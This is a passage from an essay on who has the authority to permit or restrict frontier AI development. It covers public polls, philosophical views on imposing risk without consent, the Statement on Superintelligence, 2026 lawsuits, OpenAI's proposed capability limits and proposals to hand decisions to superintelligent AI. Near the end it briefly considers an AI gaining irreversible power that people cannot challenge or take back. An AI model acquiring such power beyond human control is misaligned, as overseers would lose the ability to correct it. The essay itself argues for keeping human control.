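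In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to control the development of AI strictly. But when the EPFL AI Center asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and only 7% chose international organizations. A majority for strict rules may therefore include many people who would oppose an international authority.

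A poll also can't cancel an elected government's decision. Britain's abolition of the death penalty was valid even though most people opposed it, and an American refusal to join the model treaty would be valid for the same reason. Americans can still use the polls to argue against their representatives at the next election. People in China could not use a poll that way, even if they had answered it honestly.

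## Whether building advanced AI needs authorization as much as restricting it

An elected government that refuses the model treaty leaves its companies free to train larger AI models. People in other countries have not agreed to this training, although a dangerous model could harm them just as badly. Anyone who asks what authorizes a limit on AI should therefore also ask what authorizes training without one.

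### Who decides if there is no limit

Landemore says that, by default, a handful of AI companies and a couple of governments now decide for everyone else. In 2016, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason was that if he were an outsider, he would ask why the people involved got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI never carried out the plan.

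Truthdig's further claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public what it wants is overstated. In 2023 Anthropic helped collect principles for a model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. But neither company let the public decide whether to build more powerful systems.

Under Wenar's test, Washington's decision not to stop the companies gives them some authorization at home, because American voters can safely object to what the companies are doing and can replace a government that allows it. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's people, and the other 96% have no more say over a training run in California than they would over a cap that Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves.

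### Whether imposing a grave risk requires consent

The argument that building advanced AI needs everyone's consent draws on medicine, where a doctor may not test a drug on a patient without asking, even if it would probably help. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". On this view, a company that believes such a figure and keeps building is experimenting on everyone without permission. Truthdig compares this to a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might kill everyone in North America.

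Philosophers who study risk mostly ask for something weaker than consent. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but he says it can't be absolute, because even driving a car puts pedestrians at risk and social life would be impossible. He therefore allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all get to travel. Hansson also argues that informed consent is the wrong model for collective decisions, because it gives each person a veto.

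In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Someone the action might kill has a very strong objection, and Scanlon does not think a low probability of death makes it weaker. But forbidding every action that might kill someone would burden everyone else too heavily, so people can be expected to accept some risks as long as those who impose them take reasonable care.

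In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick gives more weight to each person's prospects before the outcome is known. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second has a 99.9% chance of leaving each child completely healthy but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks we may choose the second, because it gives each child better prospects.

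The same reasoning applies to a training run. Suppose the run has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise leads to medicines that add three years to the life of anyone who can get them. A 30-year-old who expects to live another 50 years loses one expected year and gains almost three, so the run is in their interest. Someone of the same age in a country that won't get the medicines loses the same year and gains nothing. That person could reasonably reject the run, and so could the first if the risk were 25%, because they would then lose 12.5 expected years.

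All three of these philosophers require a risk to have a justification that each person could accept, though none requires everyone to agree to the risk. A company can hardly give such a justification to people who bear the danger and get none of the benefits.

### Where the demand for humanity's consent comes from

Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that prominent researchers have argued that developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) without the explicit consent of all humanity is an impermissible imposition. This is the strongest form of the demand for consent. Rost cites an essay by Anthony Aguirre and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

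Aguirre, like Yudkowsky and Soares, argues mainly from the danger of advanced AI. Rost's reference list gives Aguirre's essay the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft", but Aguirre published it under a different one. Aguirre objects that the debate leaves out nearly all of humanity and wants an inclusive global discussion before anyone decides to go further, which is much less than requiring everyone's consent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a worldwide vote in favour would not make it safe.

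The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to the claim that Rost describes. He argues that developers are experimenting on eight billion people who couldn't give informed consent even if someone asked them, because nobody can explain or predict what such a system will do. But patients consent to anaesthetics even though doctors don't fully understand how the drugs work. To consent, patients need a reliable estimate of the risk, and nobody has one for superintelligence.

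### The freedom to build

Defenders of the companies can reply that people don't normally need permission to act. A researcher may write a book or start a firm without asking anyone, and whoever wants to stop her has to give a reason and have the authority to do it. This presumption is a good one, but John Stuart Mill, who defended it in *On Liberty* (1859), thought it no longer applied once an action carried a definite risk of damage to other people. The disagreement is then about whether a training run carries such a risk, which the sceptic denies.

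Requiring unanimous consent would also forbid almost everything. Even if only one person in a million refused, a proposal would have about 8,200 opponents worldwide. The requirement would even forbid the ban on training, because a patient waiting for a medicine hasn't agreed to wait longer. So a supporter of the cap can't demand everyone's consent to building and then impose the cap without it.

The authority would be stopping researchers who want to help patients who want the help. The difference between causing deaths, as a developer would, and failing to prevent them, as the authority would, therefore matters less than it seems. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community may forbid a dangerous activity but should compensate people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic who may not drive. By that reasoning, members of the model treaty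 would owe something to the people who lose most from the cap. They could, for example, pay for more medical research by other means.

### A needless ban and a needed ban that never came

Governments could mistakenly ban training that would have been safe, or allow training that leads to a catastrophe. About 62 million people die each year, so a ban that delays new medicines even briefly could lead to many more deaths. The table compares a ten-year ban with the risk of human extinction, for a population of 8.2 billion.

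| Share of deaths that AI would have prevented | Lives lost to a ten-year ban | Reduction in extinction risk needed to save as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 5% | 31 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |

The calculation is crude. It exaggerates the harm a ban would do by assuming that the medicines would have arrived at once. It also leaves out future generations, as well as the poverty and pain that AI might have relieved. The number of lives saved depends on how far the ban reduces the risk, so a ban that only postponed the same catastrophe would save far fewer.

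A needless ban is easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to allow development. Governments can lift the ban, and people still alive can then get the medicines it delayed, though this comes too late for those who died waiting. Extinction is irreversible, and smaller failures are also hard to undo because a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it.

But governments might never find out that a ban was needless, because nobody would run the experiments that could show large training runs were safe. And if state laboratories were exempt, a government might use its monopoly on advanced AI to make itself almost impossible to remove, which could be harder to reverse than the ban.

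The difference in reversibility therefore favours a temporary cap that applies to governments too and allows safety research to continue. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent cap, or for a treaty that members can't leave.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Rost reports more than 133,000 signatories.

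The statement reverses the default by requiring public approval before anyone could build advanced AI, much as a company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new drug. But drug regulators get that power from legislatures, whereas the statement requires public support only to lift the prohibition, not to impose it. It also doesn't define "buy-in", which could mean a worldwide majority, a majority in each country or a favorable opinion poll. The signatories can speak only for themselves, since they volunteered and nobody chose them as representatives.

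Other appeals make similar claims with as little basis. In March 2026 several former presidents and prime ministers joined AI researchers in saying that people expect their governments to regulate companies so that profit doesn't come before safety (The Elders, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, 2026). Many people probably do expect this, but the declaration cites no evidence, and these leaders no longer hold the offices voters elected them to. Landemore makes a different criticism of a July statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, saying that it calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but mentions society only as a beneficiary.

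### One lawsuit over building and another over slowing down

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new advanced models. They argue that the companies' conduct violates California's law against unfair business practices and is a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The practices they consider unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

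Nobody elected these groups either. In *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), one of them, Public Citizen, describes voters in both parties as overwhelmingly opposed to AI's development. But in a 2025 poll it lists, 64% of adults wanted a pause until the technology is proven safe, which is a more conditional view.

The groups need a different basis in court. California's voters decided in 2004 that private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. Swenson reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. If they win, the order's authority will come from a statute that elected legislators passed without AI in mind. A judge would be applying one state's law to a question that affects the whole world.

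State governments have a better claim to represent the public, though only within their own states. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Claims Journal reported that, after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

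Some of the same companies also face a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google on behalf of all paying users in the United States. They claim the companies broke antitrust law when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, because a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

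The plaintiffs in the two lawsuits seek opposite results, but both object to companies deciding the matter privately. A law from Congress would address much of that objection within the United States, whether it allowed the training or stopped it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

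Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes 2026). That is too harsh if someone other than the developers judges the safeguards, because an outside judge could stop a model. If the companies judge each other's safeguards, he is probably right.

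OpenAI says it wants to protect humanity's control over its future, but its only basis for speaking on humanity's behalf is its stated belief. OpenAI doesn't need a mandate to limit itself, but an agreement among companies would also decide how far AI may surpass everyone else. The subscribers' lawsuit shows that such an agreement could be illegal without government approval.

### Handing decisions to AI

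The proposal came five days after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

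All three men said they were defending human control, but they lead companies whose systems might take it away, and no voters chose them. Amodei at least appealed to democratic processes, which leave the decision to voters, though only to those in democracies.

Making better decisions than people would not give a superintelligence a right to rule. Rost tests the idea of giving a superintelligence limited authority against six standards for governing institutions and finds that it fails four. Rost thinks better design might solve two of these problems, by restricting what the system decides and by making the arrangement more resilient. It is harder to solve the other two, which are that people might be unable to understand the system's reasons or to challenge it effectively. A legislature, by contrast, can delegate interest rates to a central bank because it can judge the results and take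 the power back.

Voters who handed power to a superintelligence might not be able to take it back, and their children would never have had a choice. That decision would need much stronger authorization than a ten-year cap, which people could let expire.
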